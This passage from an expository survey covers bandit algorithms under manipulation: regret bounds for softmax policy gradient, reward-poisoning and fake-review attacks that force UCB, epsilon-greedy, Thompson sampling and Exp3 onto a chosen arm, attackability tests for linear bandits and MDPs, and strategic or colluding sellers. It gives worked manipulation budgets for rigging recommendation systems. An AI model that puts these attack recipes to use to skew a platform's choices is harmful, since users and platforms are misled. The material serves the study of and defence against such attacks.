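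Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, nevertheless prove logarithmic regret for learning rates below a threshold that matches the conjecture of Baudry and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Lattimore's construction needs a number of arms that grows with log T, so for a fixed number of arms it covers only horizons up to a size exponential in that number. Jia and Ouyang's bound contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of arms. For ten arms with unit variance, one gap of 0.1, the other gaps equal to 1 and a learning rate at half the threshold, the constant is about 4 × 10¹⁴. Regret is eventually logarithmic, but the bound is uninformative for the first hundred trillion rounds.

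A very small learning rate can make a regret bound too large to be informative. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves a logarithmic bound, without the exponential constant, for the ordinary round-by-round algorithm. With ten arms, a smallest gap of 0.1, a largest gap of 1 and a million rounds, the bound requires a learning rate of about 0.000005. If the unspecified constant is set to 1, the bound is then about 60 million, sixty times what an algorithm would lose by playing the worst arm every time.

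### How someone who sets the rewards could speed up commitment

These theorems all concern honest rewards. Together with the update rules, they suggest several ways a manipulator could cause or hasten lock-in, though the steps from theorem to attack below are inferences.

The simplest manipulation is to raise every reward. Adding c to all rewards has the same effect as lowering a fixed baseline by c, since (r + c) − b = r − (b − c). Chung and colleagues proved that a negative baseline makes an endless run on the bad arm possible when the arms pay 1 and 0. A learner with a baseline of 0.5 is safe on those arms, but adding 0.6 to every reward it records lowers its effective baseline to −0.1 and makes lock-in possible. For natural policy gradient on A and B, adding 0.5 to both arms' rewards raises the probability of an endless run on B from the first round from 0.24 to 0.41. A still pays 0.2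 more than B, so checking which arm looks better would not reveal the manipulation. Greedy's choices would not change, because both averages rise by the same amount. A baseline equal to the learner's current expected reward would also rise by 0.5 and cancel the change.

With linear reward-inaction, a manipulator can make lock-in possible without changing which arm has the better record. Suppose p_A = 0.7, p_B = 0.5 and C = 1.5. The algorithm is infallible because C is below the limit of 1/p_B = 2. If the manipulator turns enough of B's failures into successes to raise its recorded success rate to 0.68, the limit falls to 1/0.68 ≈ 1.47 and the algorithm becomes fallible. The theorem of Lamberton and colleagues applies directly to the recorded results as long as the falsification continues at the same rate. The number of falsified results therefore grows in proportion to the number of times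 the algorithm tries B.

Softmax policy gradient resists this kind of attack. The argument in *Small steps no more* that rules out an endless run assumes only that rewards are bounded, so it appears to hold for falsified rewards too. To make the sum of q(t) finite, the manipulator would have to record ever larger rewards for B. For q(t) to fall like 1/t², those rewards would have to grow in proportion to t.

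Lock-in doesn't require an endless run, however, and falsifying the best arm's results takes far less manipulation. In Baudry and colleagues' example, A gives a reward of +1 or −1 with mean 0.1, and B always gives 0. If the manipulator records every result of A as −1 and η = 0.5, each play of A soon cuts A's probability by a factor of about e. The algorithm then plays A only about a dozen times in 20,000 rounds, and its regret is close to the maximum of 2,000. No single change exceeds 2, so the total manipulation is at most about 24. With η = 0.05, the algorithm plays A about 85 times, so the manipulator has to falsify about seven times as many results.

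## How much manipulation does it take to force an algorithm onto a bad arm?

The attack on softmax policy gradient in the last section needed little manipulation because it changed only the best arm's results. Similar attacks work on algorithms that explore much better. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) analyses them for epsilon-greedy and UCB. An outside attacker sees each choice and reward, and can change the reward before the algorithm records it. The attacker picks a suboptimal target arm and wants the algorithm to play it in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The total manipulation is the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards. An attack succeeds only if this sum is sublinear in T, so that the average change per round goes to zero.

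### Lowering the rivals and raising the target

Suppose the attacker wants arm B (mean 0.5) to beat arm A (mean 0.7). One way is to add slightly more than 0.2 to every reward from B. If this works, the algorithm plays B in almost every round, and the attacker has to alter the reward each time. Over a million rounds, these additions total about 200,000, which is about as much reward as the algorithm loses by playing B instead of A. Jun and colleagues point out that raising the target arm's rewards like this always requires a total amount of manipulation linear in the number of rounds, T.

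The other way is to lower A's rewards. The attacker then pays only when the algorithm plays A, which it seldom does once A looks worse. For the version of UCB in the first section, setting the two arms' scores equal at the end of a million rounds gives these approximate totals:

| Change to A's rewards | A's apparent mean | Plays of A | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.3 | 0.4 | 2,500 | 750 |
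| Subtract 0.5 | 0.2 | 300 | 150 |
| Record every result as 0 | 0 | 108 | 76 |

In every row, the algorithm loses nearly 200,000. Larger changes add up to less manipulation in total because UCB returns less often to an arm that looks very bad.

The table assumes that the attacker knows the true means. Jun and colleagues' attacker doesn't, and works from the recorded averages. Whenever epsilon-greedy plays a rival of the target, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to bring the rival's average to 2β(n) below the target's, where n is the number of times the algorithm has played the target and

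β(n) = √((2σ²/n) × log(π²Kn²/(3δ))).

Here K is the number of arms and σ measures the noise in the rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's unmanipulated average stays within β of its true mean in all rounds. Any later drop in the target's average is therefore less than 2β(n), which is too small to put it below the rival's. Epsilon-greedy picks the target whenever it isn't exploring at random.

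The total manipulation needed depends on how often epsilon-greedy tries A at random. With the exploration rate of 200/t from the first section, it does so about 950 times in a million rounds, and the attacker has to lower those rewards by a little over 0.2 on average, for a total of about 200. In general, the total is of order log T if the exploration rate shrinks like 1/t. Jun and colleagues simulated two arms with a gap of 0.1 and noise of 0.1. In 10,000 rounds, epsilon-greedy played the worse arm 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it.

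Their attack on UCB adds a margin to the 2β so that UCB's bonus doesn't soon bring it back to the better arm. The total manipulation is also of order log T. In a simulation, UCB played the worse arm in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without the attack. Most of the manipulation came near the beginning, when the attacker pushed the better arm's average far down.

### Why a suppressed arm stays away

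*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) considers a weaker attacker who can't alter genuine feedback but can add fake records. For example, someone who wants a recommendation app to favour one restaurant could register accounts and post false reviews of any restaurant. The fake ratings must lie in the valid range, such as one to five stars.

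The attack relies on a suppression lemma for UCB with a bonus of 3σ√(log t / N), where N is the number of samples of the arm, real and fake together. Suppose a rival's average is at least 3σd below the target's, after an allowance of 2β for chance error. Then, with high probability, UCB doesn't play the rival again until at least round

exp(N d²).

While UCB does not pull the rival, the rival's average and N stay fixed, and only the bonus grows, because of the log t. The bonus makes up for the low average once it reaches 3σd, which happens when log t = N d². Here d is the margin in units of 3σ and does not depend on the true gap between the arms.

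With d = 0.5, UCB does not pull a rival arm with 28 samples until about round 1,100. With 56 samples the delay lasts until round 1.2 million, which is enough for a horizon of a million, and with 83 it lasts for a billion rounds. A fixed number of fake records therefore only delays UCB, which eventually tries the arm again and receives honest rewards. With on the order of log T fake records, an attacker can keep UCB from pulling the arm for the whole horizon.

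For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 with σ = 0.1, and B's average is already reliable at 0.5. With a margin of d = 0.5, A's average has to be 0.15 lower, at 0.35. If UCB has 28 genuine rewards from A that average 0.7, adding 28 fake zeros lowers the average to 0.35 and raises the number of samples to 56. This keeps UCB on B for a million rounds.

Noisier rewards make this harder because the attacker can't push an average below the bottom of the reward range. For rewards of 0 or 1, the standard choice is σ = 0.5. With B's average at 0.5, the margin d can then be at most 1/3, and A needs about 120 samples, nearly all of them zeros.

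Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on film ratings, with UCB choosing among ten films and the least popular as the target. After a million rounds, UCB had chosen the target 99.68% of the time. When the same number of fake ratings were added at random times, UCB chose it only 0.02% of the time, presumably because the popular films already had many honest ratings to dilute the fake ones. The attack worked equally well when the attacker could add at most ten fake ratings per film at a time and then had to wait before adding more. Each batch keeps UCB from choosing the film until the next batch is due.

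The method also works against Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and any other algorithm that pulls an arm only a sublinear number of times if that arm's average stays below another's.

### The least an attacker can spend

An attacker who can change rewards by any amount can do better than log T against UCB. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, found attacks on UCB and Thompson sampling that cost only about √(log T), and proved that none can cost less, apart from factors of order log log T. An early draft of that paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, has the simplest explanation. If UCB plays a rival c times in all, the attacker has to close the true gap Δ and also offset the bonus, which costs about

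c × (Δ + 3σ√(log T / c)) = cΔ + 3σ√(c log T).

Both terms grow with c, so the attacker should make the rival look very bad on its first play. With σ = 1, a gap of 1 and a million rounds, one false result about 12 below the true one is enough. Increasing the number of rounds from a million to a trillion raises the second term by only 41%.

If the attacker doesn't know the horizon T, Zuo's attack makes the margin grow exponentially with the number of times UCB has played the rival. UCB then plays each rival at most about 0.5 × log log T times, or twice in a million rounds. In simulations with the same σ, gap and horizon, this attack changed rewards by a total of 15.9 against UCB and 19.7 against Thompson sampling. The earlier attack by Jun and colleagues changed them by 241.7 against UCB.

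Zuo's lower bounds have small constants. For two arms and a long enough horizon, if the attacker's total manipulation is less than Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1, then with probability 0.9 UCB plays the best arm in more than 1/26 of rounds. In the simulated example this threshold is 0.82, about a twentieth of the manipulation the attack used. The bounds establish how the required manipulation grows with T and that no constant amount works forever, but they are a poor estimate of how much manipulation should worry an operator.

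Epsilon-greedy takes more manipulation to attack. Zuo proves that with an exploration rate proportional to 1/t, the total manipulation must be of order Δ log T. Epsilon-greedy keeps trying every arm at random however bad its record, so one very low false result doesn't prevent later tries, and the attacker must offset the true reward from each of them.

Greedy takes the least manipulation because it has neither a growing bonus nor random tries, so a constant amount is enough for any horizon, as in the first section. With normally distributed rewards, the attacker has to push A's first result below the lowest average that B will ever reach, which means lowering it by the gap plus a few multiples of σ.

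A more general result, which Zuo takes from earlier work, is that if an algorithm has low regret R on honest data, an attacker can make its regret linear by changing rewards by a total of order R. For A and B, the attacker can subtract 0.4 from each of A's rewards, so that A appears to have a mean of 0.3. B then looks like the best arm, and each play of A appears to add 0.2 to the regret. If the algorithm's guarantee also covers this falsified problem, it plays A at most R/0.2 times, so the changes total at most 2R. For an algorithm with a regret of 138 after a million rounds, changes totaling at most 276 can therefore cause a loss of nearly 200,000. Low regret reduces the manipulation needed because a low-regret algorithm rarely plays arms that look bad.

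### Targets at the bottom of the scale

If the target arm already gives the worst possible reward, the attacker has to raise its reward as well as lower the rewards of the other arms, because no other arm can be made to look worse than the target.

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) studies attacks on algorithms for adversarial bandits, where rewards don't have to follow any fixed distribution and regret is measured against the best single arm in hindsight. Algorithms such as Exp3 have sublinear regret for every bounded sequence of rewards, but this guarantee applies to the rewards they record, which the attacker can change. If the attacker replaces the reward of every other arm with the minimum, the attacker's target arm is the best one in the recorded sequence, and an algorithm with low regret has to play it almost always.

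Suppose the algorithm's regret is of order T^α, with α = 1/2 for Exp3. If the target arm's reward is always at least ρ above the minimum, every play of another arm adds at least ρ to the recorded regret. The number of such plays, and hence the total manipulation, is at most of order T^α/ρ, and the attacker needs to know only α.

If the target may give the minimum reward, the attacker also raises its recorded reward to at least t^(−(1−α)/2) above the minimum in round t. For Exp3 this is t^(−1/4), or about 0.03 in round one million. Because this increase shrinks over time, the total manipulation is of order T^((1+α)/2), or T^(3/4) for Exp3, whereas a fixed increase would make it linear in T. Ma and Zhou prove that any attack that works without knowing the algorithm needs total manipulation of at least this order. In adversarial bandits, an algorithm forced onto a target can still have sublinear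 regret. For example, if the best arm gives a reward of 1/√T in every round and the target gives 0, always playing the target leads to regret of only √T.

Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, found the exact balance for an attacker who can add fake records to UCB's warm-up data but can't interfere once UCB starts choosing. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the target's true mean be 0. To keep the target's average at some level ρ through T honest zeros, the attacker needs about Tρ fake ones. Each rival needs about 9σ² log T / ρ² fake zeros, so that its bonus shrinks to ρ. The total,

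Tρ + (K − 1) × 9σ² log T / ρ²,

is smallest when the attacker spends twice as much on the target as on all the rivals together. It is then of order T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3).

With two arms, σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the best ρ is about 0.04. The attacker adds about 39,600 fake successes for the target and 19,800 fake failures for the rival, a total of about 6% of the number of rounds. If the target's mean were 0.5, about 120 fake failures for the rival would be enough. Zeng and colleagues mention Amazon sellers who pay for five-star reviews of their own products. By their result, this tactic makes sense for a product that customers rate close to the minimum, but for most targets, suppressing the competition takes far fewer fake records.

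The table below shows how the amount of manipulation grows with T for a fixed number of arms. For the results of Zuo and of Ma and Zhou, this amount is the sum of the changes to rewards. For the rows on fake records, it is the number of fake records.

| Algorithm and setting | Order of the cheapest attack |
|---|---|
| Greedy | constant |
| UCB or Thompson sampling, unlimited changes to rewards | √(log T) |
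| Epsilon-greedy with exploration rate proportional to 1/t | log T |
| UCB, fake records in the valid range, target well above the bottom | log T |
| UCB, fake records in the valid range, target at the bottom | T^(2/3) (log T)^(1/3) |
| Exp3, target possibly at the bottom, attacker doesn't know the algorithm | T^(3/4) |

All these results assume a learner that accepts every record as genuine. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the learner a simple test. After each play, the learner computes a confidence interval around the arm's running average. All these intervals should contain the arm's true mean, so if they have no point in common, the learner concludes that somebody has tampered with the data. The probability of a false alarm is at most δ. The test detects the usual attacks because they suddenly lower the rewards of an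 arm whose first rewards were genuine.

With this test, whether an undetected attack on UCB can succeed depends partly on luck. It cannot succeed if the first reward recorded for the first arm UCB plays is more than β(1) above the target's true mean. For two arms with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β(1) is 0.31, so if B is the target, a first reward above 0.81 from A rules out an undetected attack. If the rewards are normally distributed, this happens 13% of the time when A's mean is 0.7 and 97% of the time when it is 1. The test therefore protects best when the gap between the arms is large, which is when a successful attack does the most damage. It would not detect an attacker who lowered an arm's rewards by the same amount from the first play, because the recorded rewards would show no change.

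### Problems that resist

The attacks so far rely on the arms being unrelated, so false results for A don't change the algorithm's estimate of B. When the arms are related and the algorithm uses that relationship, lowering its estimate of one arm can raise its estimate of another.

Wang, Xu and Wang study this question for linear bandits, where all arms share the same unknown weights, in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021). They call a problem attackable for a target arm if, for any algorithm with sublinear regret, there is an attack whose total manipulation is sublinear and which makes the algorithm play the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

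In their example, the arms have features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the true weights are (1, 1). The mean rewards are therefore 1, 3 and 1, and the attacker's target is the first arm. Suppose an attack of sublinear cost succeeds against LinUCB, the version of UCB for linear bandits. LinUCB then plays the first arm in almost every round, and the unaltered rewards from that arm outweigh the falsified ones, so LinUCB learns that the second weight is 1. If the attacker shifts its estimate of the first weight to α, the other two arms appear to be worth 2 + α and 2 − α. At least one of these is 2 or more for any α, while the first arm appears to be worth only 1, so LinUCB won't keep choosing the first arm and the attack fails.

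Without the third arm, the attack works. The attacker falsifies the second arm's rewards to match the weights (−2, 1), which makes that arm look worth 0. The attack fails when the third arm is present because the same false weights would make the third arm look worth 4.

Wang and colleagues turn this reasoning into a test that covers every linear bandit. Let x be the target's features and θ the true weights. The attacker looks for false weights w that maximise a margin ε, subject to three constraints:

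- x·w = x·θ, so the false weights give the target its true mean.
- x·w ≥ y·w + ε for the features y of every other arm, so the target looks best by at least ε.
- The length of w is at most 1, the same limit that applies to the true weights.

The problem is attackable exactly when the largest possible ε is positive. In the three-arm example, before rescaling to satisfy the length limit, the attacker's best choice is α = 0, which gives ε = −1.

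If ε is positive, the attacker records every other arm's rewards as though w were the true weights and leaves the target's rewards alone. The algorithm then faces a linear bandit in which the target is the best arm. If its regret is sublinear, it plays the other arms in a vanishing share of rounds, and the attacker changes rewards only in those rounds. If ε is not positive, then by the theorem even plain LinUCB withstands every attack whose total manipulation grows sublinearly. Wang and colleagues also give an attack that doesn't require knowing θ. It first collects rewards from the target to estimate whether the problem is attackable. It succeeds even against Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm designed to tolerate corrupted rewards.

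Unrelated arms are always attackable under this test. Earlier work on ordinary bandits therefore attributed the weakness to the algorithms, although it depends partly on the problem.

### Attacks on sequences of decisions

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to linear Markov decision processes, a model of reinforcement learning in which both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state are linear in known features. The attacker's target is now a policy, which prescribes an action in every state. The attacker looks for false reward weights, one set for each step of an episode, that give the true reward for every action the target policy takes. In each state the policy visits, the weights must also make its action look better than every other action by at least ε, counting all rewards to the end of the episode. As before, the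 length of the weights is limited, and the problem is attackable exactly when the largest achievable ε is positive.

The attacker manipulates feedback only when the learner departs from the target policy, and a learner with sublinear regret departs in a vanishing share of episodes. An attacker who has to estimate the environment while attacking needs more manipulation, of order T^(3/4) over T episodes, and this guarantee holds only under extra conditions. When the largest ε is negative, any successful attack on the standard algorithm LSVI-UCB requires total manipulation linear in T. The main text's argument for an ε of exactly zero covers only attacks that change rewards in the way the test describes.

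Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks. The tasks aren't linear, so they trained a neural network to find features that make each one approximately linear. They collected 100 of these feature sets that the test classified as attackable and 100 that it classified as robust, and attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes. The target policies included running backwards in Half-Cheetah, a task that normally rewards a simulated two-legged robot for running forwards.

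| Task | Test said attackable: cost grew sublinearly | Test said attackable: learner adopted the target policy | Test said robust: attack failed, judged by cost | Test said robust: attack failed, judged by behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

Predictions that a task is attackable are more convincing than predictions that it is robust. When an attack fails, a different one might still succeed, and the tested attack succeeded in up to 12% of the cases predicted to be robust. Training the features also involves randomness, so the same task could be classified as attackable in one run and robust in another. The classification therefore describes the learned representation, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say it may not carry over to the task itself.

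### Is the attacker's false account a decoy?

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that the test for reinforcement learning reduces to the one for linear bandits when each episode has only one decision. Both tests closely resemble the definition of a decoy. The comparison below is an inference from the definitions.

The attacker's false weights, like a decoy, must give one suboptimal arm its true mean reward and make that arm look best. Almost all of the data come from that arm, so a wrong estimate of its reward can't last, whether the error arose by chance or from a sublinear amount of falsification.

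In the earlier example of a web page with two design options, the true weights were (0.6, 0.2), and the weights (0.2, −0.2) were a decoy for the page with the first option on and the second off. An attacker who wants that page shown can record the rewards of the other three pages as if the decoy weights were true, which makes the best page appear to be worth 0 instead of 0.8. The attacker can't do this for a page with the first option off, because such a page has a negative mean, and under any weights the best of the four pages has a mean of at least zero. A problem with a decoy is therefore attackable for some suboptimal arms but not necessarily all.

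The length limit on the weights, like the list of possible functions for decoys, specifies which false accounts count as possible. If the learner's list contains exactly the weights within the limit, the two conditions admit the same accounts. The limit alone can determine whether the test classifies a problem as robust. Suppose two arms have features (0, 1) and (0.1, 2), the true weights are (1, 1), and the first arm is the target. Making it look best requires a first weight below −10, so if the limit is 10, the test classifies the problem as robust. This robustness applies to a learner that rules out weights longer than 10. A learner that only fits the recorded rewards would, after enough falsified results from the second arm, estimate a first weight below −10 and settle on the target.

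To force a low-regret learner onto a bad arm, an attacker must make that arm look strictly better than the others, whereas greedy can get stuck on a bad arm that only appears tied for best. Suppose the learner considers two possibilities for the mean rewards of arms A and B, the true means (0.7, 0.5) and the alternative (0.5, 0.5). If misleading warm-up data favour the alternative and greedy breaks ties in favour of B, it can stay on B forever. If an attacker falsifies A's rewards to match the alternative, the two arms look equally good, and a low-regret learner may still play A half of the time.

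An algorithm can be vulnerable even when the margin is zero, because the test assumes that the attacker leaves the target's rewards alone. Consider two unrelated arms with rewards between 0 and 1 and a target whose mean is 0. The rival's mean can't be below 0, so no decoy can keep the target at its true mean and make it strictly better than its rival, which means no decoy has a positive margin. But Zeng and colleagues' attack on targets at the bottom of the scale still forces UCB onto this arm with a sublinear amount of manipulation, by raising the target's average by an amount that shrinks as T grows.

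The decoy theorem applies to the greedy algorithm, while the attackability result applies to algorithms with sublinear regret. On unmanipulated data, these algorithms escape decoys because they keep checking the other arms. An attacker can still trap them on a decoy by falsifying the rewards from those checks, and needs only a sublinear budget because the checks are rare.

The attacker has nothing to imitate in a problem without a decoy, such as the earlier example in which the learner knows that the means of A and B add up to 1.2. To make B look best, the attacker has to convince the learner that B's mean is above 0.6 when it is 0.5, and B's true rewards are evidence against this in every round. If the learner pools all the data, the falsification has to average at least 0.1 per round, or about 100,000 over a million rounds. If the learner didn't know the sum of the means, the attacker could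 keep UCB on B with a total falsification of 76.

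## What changes when the manipulator is an arm or a customer pursuing its own interest?

The attacks in the last section needed little manipulation because an outsider could lower the best arm's recorded rewards. Many of the people who gain from an algorithm's choices cannot do that. A restaurant can improve its own ratings by giving its diners a free dessert, but it has no such influence over the ratings of the restaurant across the street. It also wants to attract customers rather than harm the algorithm, so it will stop paying for better ratings when they no longer bring in more customers.

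### Arms that pay for their own promotion

Feng and colleagues, whose restaurants appeared in the first section, treat each arm as a seller who wants the algorithm to play that arm as often as possible. Whenever this happens, the seller may add something to the reward, up to a fixed budget for the whole game. For a UCB rule with bonus 3s√(ln T / n), where s measures the noise in the rewards, an arm with gap D and budget B gets on average at most

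max(3B/D, 81s² ln T / D²) + 3

plays in T rounds, whatever the sellers do.

Random error in an inferior arm's average, the bonus, and the added reward can each raise the arm's score above its true mean. The proof bounds each by a third of D, the gap between that mean and the best arm's. Once the arm has 81s² ln T / D² plays, the bonus is at most D/3, and with high probability the random error is no larger than the bonus. Once it has 3B/D plays, the added reward averages at most D/3 per play. After both thresholds, the arm's score is therefore at most the best arm's true mean. The best arm's own score is almost always at least that high, so UCB hardly ever plays the inferior arm again.

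With means of 0.7 for arm A and 0.5 for arm B, s = 0.5 and a million rounds, the second term is about 7,000 plays, and a budget below about 466 doesn't change the bound. With a budget of 1,000, the bound is 15,000 plays. A rough calculation gives about 5,000, because B's average is 0.5 + 1,000/n after n plays and falls to 0.7 at n = 5,000. Those plays add 1,000 to the learner's regret, so each unit of the seller's budget adds about one unit of regret. To get B played in half of the million rounds, the seller would need a budget of about 100,000. The outsider in the last section kept UCB on B in nearly every round with a total manipulation of 76.

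Linear regret therefore requires a manipulation budget that grows in proportion to T. Feng and colleagues prove bounds of the same order for Thompson sampling and for epsilon-greedy with an exploration rate proportional to 1/t. Greedy lacks the protection that all these algorithms get from continued exploration, so a single faked success can be enough to lock it in.

### Why the seller spends everything at once

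Against UCB, a seller's dominant strategy is to spend the whole budget the first time the algorithm plays the seller's arm. This strategy is at least as good as any other, whatever the other sellers do.

A seller does better to spend money on the first play than to wait until the competition has weakened, because that money then counts towards the arm's average in every later round. This is true even though a large early boost brings many plays quickly, and these plays dilute the boost and shrink the arm's bonus while the rivals' bonuses are still large.

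To prove that the first effect is always stronger, Feng and colleagues compare two runs with matched random rewards. The seller spends everything at once in the first run and follows some other plan in the second. At any point, either the arm has had more plays in the first run, or each rival has had the same number of plays in both. In the second case, the arm faces the same competition in both runs but has a higher score in the first. If rewards have a ceiling, such as five stars, the seller can't spend everything on one play, and the dominant strategy is to raise every rating to the ceiling until the money runs out.

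When all sellers play this way and there is one inferior arm, regret is at least B/2 minus a term of order log T, so the upper bound is tight up to a constant factor. In simulations with means of 5, 8 and 10 over 10,000 rounds, regret rose roughly in proportion to the inferior arms' total budget. Giving the best arm a budget too made little difference, because the algorithm plays that arm so often that any added reward soon has little effect on its average.

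The result still holds if a seller lowers its own arm's rewards, but it requires that nobody lowers the best arm's. Jun and colleagues showed that when someone can lower them, a budget of order log T is enough to cause linear regret. As described in the first section, the algorithm rarely plays an arm whose past rewards look low, so it collects little data to correct the mistake. A restaurant that posts fake one-star reviews of its rival therefore counts as an outside attacker, although it acts out of self-interest. Feng and colleagues mention that other researchers have applied the result to platforms that pay users to try unfamiliar products. Payment tends to inflate ratings, which the algorithms can tolerate.

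*Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2021) extends the analysis to algorithms that choose several arms at a time, as when a crowdsourcing platform picks a group of workers. Its version of UCB adds B_max/n to the bonus of an arm that has been chosen n times, where B_max is the largest budget of any arm. With m arms, the algorithm's regret is of order m log T + m B_max. The platform has to know B_max in advance, which isn't necessary for ordinary UCB in the model of Feng and colleagues. Dong and colleagues conjecture that every algorithm's regret must grow at least in proportion to B_max.

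### Arms that keep part of the reward

Now suppose the seller cares about money rather than the number of plays. In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017), the chosen arm receives a reward between 0 and 1, passes some of it to the learner and keeps the rest. A contractor who decides how much of a saving to share with the client is in this position.

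Suppose arm 1 earns 1 whenever it is played and arm 2 earns 0.8, and the learner uses Exp3, the algorithm from the last section with low regret on any sequence of rewards. If the arms compete, arm 1 can pass on slightly more than 0.8 to the learner, be played in almost every round and keep almost 0.2 each time. If neither arm passes on anything, the learner gets nothing from either, and Exp3 plays each about half the time. Arm 1 then keeps 0.5 per round on average and arm 2 keeps 0.4, so both do better than they would by competing.

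An arrangement like this lasts only if neither seller can gain much by breaking it alone. Game theorists call this an approximate Nash equilibrium; in an exact one, neither seller could gain anything. Braverman and colleagues show that the learner's low regret makes the arrangement stable. For example, suppose two arms both earn 1 and each seller sees what the other passes on. Each passes on nothing until the other passes on something, and then passes on everything from then on.

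A seller who breaks the agreement by passing on w keeps 1 − w in each round it wins. The rival now offers the full 1, so the learner loses the same amount in that round by not choosing the rival. If the learner's total regret is at most δ, the seller who broke the agreement can gain at most about δ + 1 over the whole game. This bound is sublinear in T, so the two strategies form an approximate equilibrium in which the learner receives zero.

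The sellers can also collude when they see only which arm the learner plays. They aim for equal shares. A seller passes on a small amount, θ = √(δ/T), when it has had fewer plays and is less likely to get the next one, and otherwise passes on nothing. This steers a low-regret learner back towards the neglected arm. If one seller gets too far ahead, the other punishes it by passing on everything. With a regret bound of δ = √(T log T), θ is about 0.06 for a million rounds and shrinks as T grows. The learner's total income is sublinear, of order √(Tδ).

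In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.8, the learner plays both arms equally often and correctly records what it receives. Regret in true rewards is 0.1 per round, because half the plays go to the worse arm. But the arms produce an average of 0.9 per round, and the learner receives almost none of it. When both arms earn 1, regret in true rewards is zero and the learner still receives nothing. The linear loss therefore doesn't come from lock-in, and more exploration wouldn't reduce it.

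Braverman and colleagues prove only that there is an approximate equilibrium that is bad for the learner. The sellers might settle on a better one, and whether a low-regret algorithm always has such an equilibrium was an open question. With two arms, the sellers can collude whatever the arms' means, if they agree on unequal shares where necessary. With K arms, the proof requires the two highest means to differ by at most 1/K of the highest. If the best arm is much better than the rest, its seller earns more by competing than by taking an equal share.

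### Paying sellers to tell the truth

The learner can do better by giving up low regret in the usual sense and running something like a second-price auction. Braverman and colleagues have the learner ask each arm to report its mean, choose the arm that reports the highest, and require it to pass on the second-highest reported mean in every round. If the arm ever passes on a different amount, the learner stops playing it.

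A seller might lie about the mean, so the learner rewards honest reports with extra plays at the end, when the sellers may keep everything. A seller who passes on w as its report gets u + log w extra plays, where u is a constant large enough for the smallest mean. If the true mean is μ, the part of the seller's expected gain that depends on w is

μ log w − w,

which is largest at w = μ. For the arms that earn 1 and 0.8, everything outside the main phase takes about seven rounds. The learner therefore receives 0.8 in nearly every round.

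No mechanism can guarantee the learner more than the second-highest mean, because the best arm's seller needs to offer only slightly more than the runner-up. The benchmark for the learner's regret is therefore the second-highest mean instead of the highest.

The mechanism of Braverman and colleagues requires sellers to pass on more than they earned in some rounds, since a seller's mean may exceed its latest reward. Often sellers can't do this. For example, a merchant who owes a commission on each sale can hide a sale but can't invent one. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) studies the case where sellers can pass on at most what they earned. Under this restriction, the mechanism has regret of order T^(2/3) against the second-best mean. Its testing phase has a fixed length, so sellers know in advance how long they can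 keep part of their rewards, and the learner has to pay them a bonus proportional to that length to stop them.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues let the length depend on what the sellers report. The learner plays the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm when its reported average is clearly below the leader's. The last arm left must then keep its reported average at or above roughly the runner-up's, or the game ends and its seller gets no bonus. At the end, each seller receives a payment:

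- The winner gets back the difference between its own reported average and the runner-up's, multiplied by its number of plays.
- Every other seller gets 16 log T divided by the difference between the leader's reported average and its own, plus the last reward it reported.

A seller who hides rewards lowers the arm's average, so the learner drops the arm sooner. The seller then has fewer rounds in which to hide rewards, and the seller's payment also shrinks. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a dominant strategy, even for a seller who has lied earlier. With means of 0.7 and 0.5 and a million rounds, the losing seller's payment is about 1,100, and the winner gets back 0.2 per play.

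With these payments counted as losses, regret against the second-best mean is of order log T divided by the gaps. When the gaps are tiny, it is at most of order √(KT log T). If each seller hides at most M in total, regret grows in proportion to M once M exceeds the logarithmic term. In that case, the benchmark for the learner's income is the second-highest mean that the sellers report, which may be lower than the true one.

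### Arms that misdescribe themselves

In contextual problems, sellers can also manipulate the learner by misreporting the features on which it bases its choice, without changing the rewards. Websites do this when they add popular search terms to pages that have little to do with them. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies sellers who see their arms' true features in each round, can report any features they like, and want as many plays as possible. The reward depends on the true features.

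Suppose two products each suit a different half of a site's visitors. A product earns 0.8 on average from a visitor it suits and 0.3 from any other. If both sellers report a perfect fit for every visitor, the products always look equally good, and the site can only pick at random. It then earns an average of 0.55 per visitor instead of 0.8.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the learner plays the arm with the highest reported value and ignores the sellers' incentives, regret is linear in every Nash equilibrium of any problem where random choice has linear regret. This holds even if the learner knows exactly how features translate into rewards. LinUCB and an algorithm that tolerates falsified features also have linear regret in these problems. The latter's guarantee depends on the total falsification, which nothing limits here because a false description costs the seller nothing.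 Self-promoting arms are less dangerous in the model of Feng and colleagues because every exaggeration uses up money.

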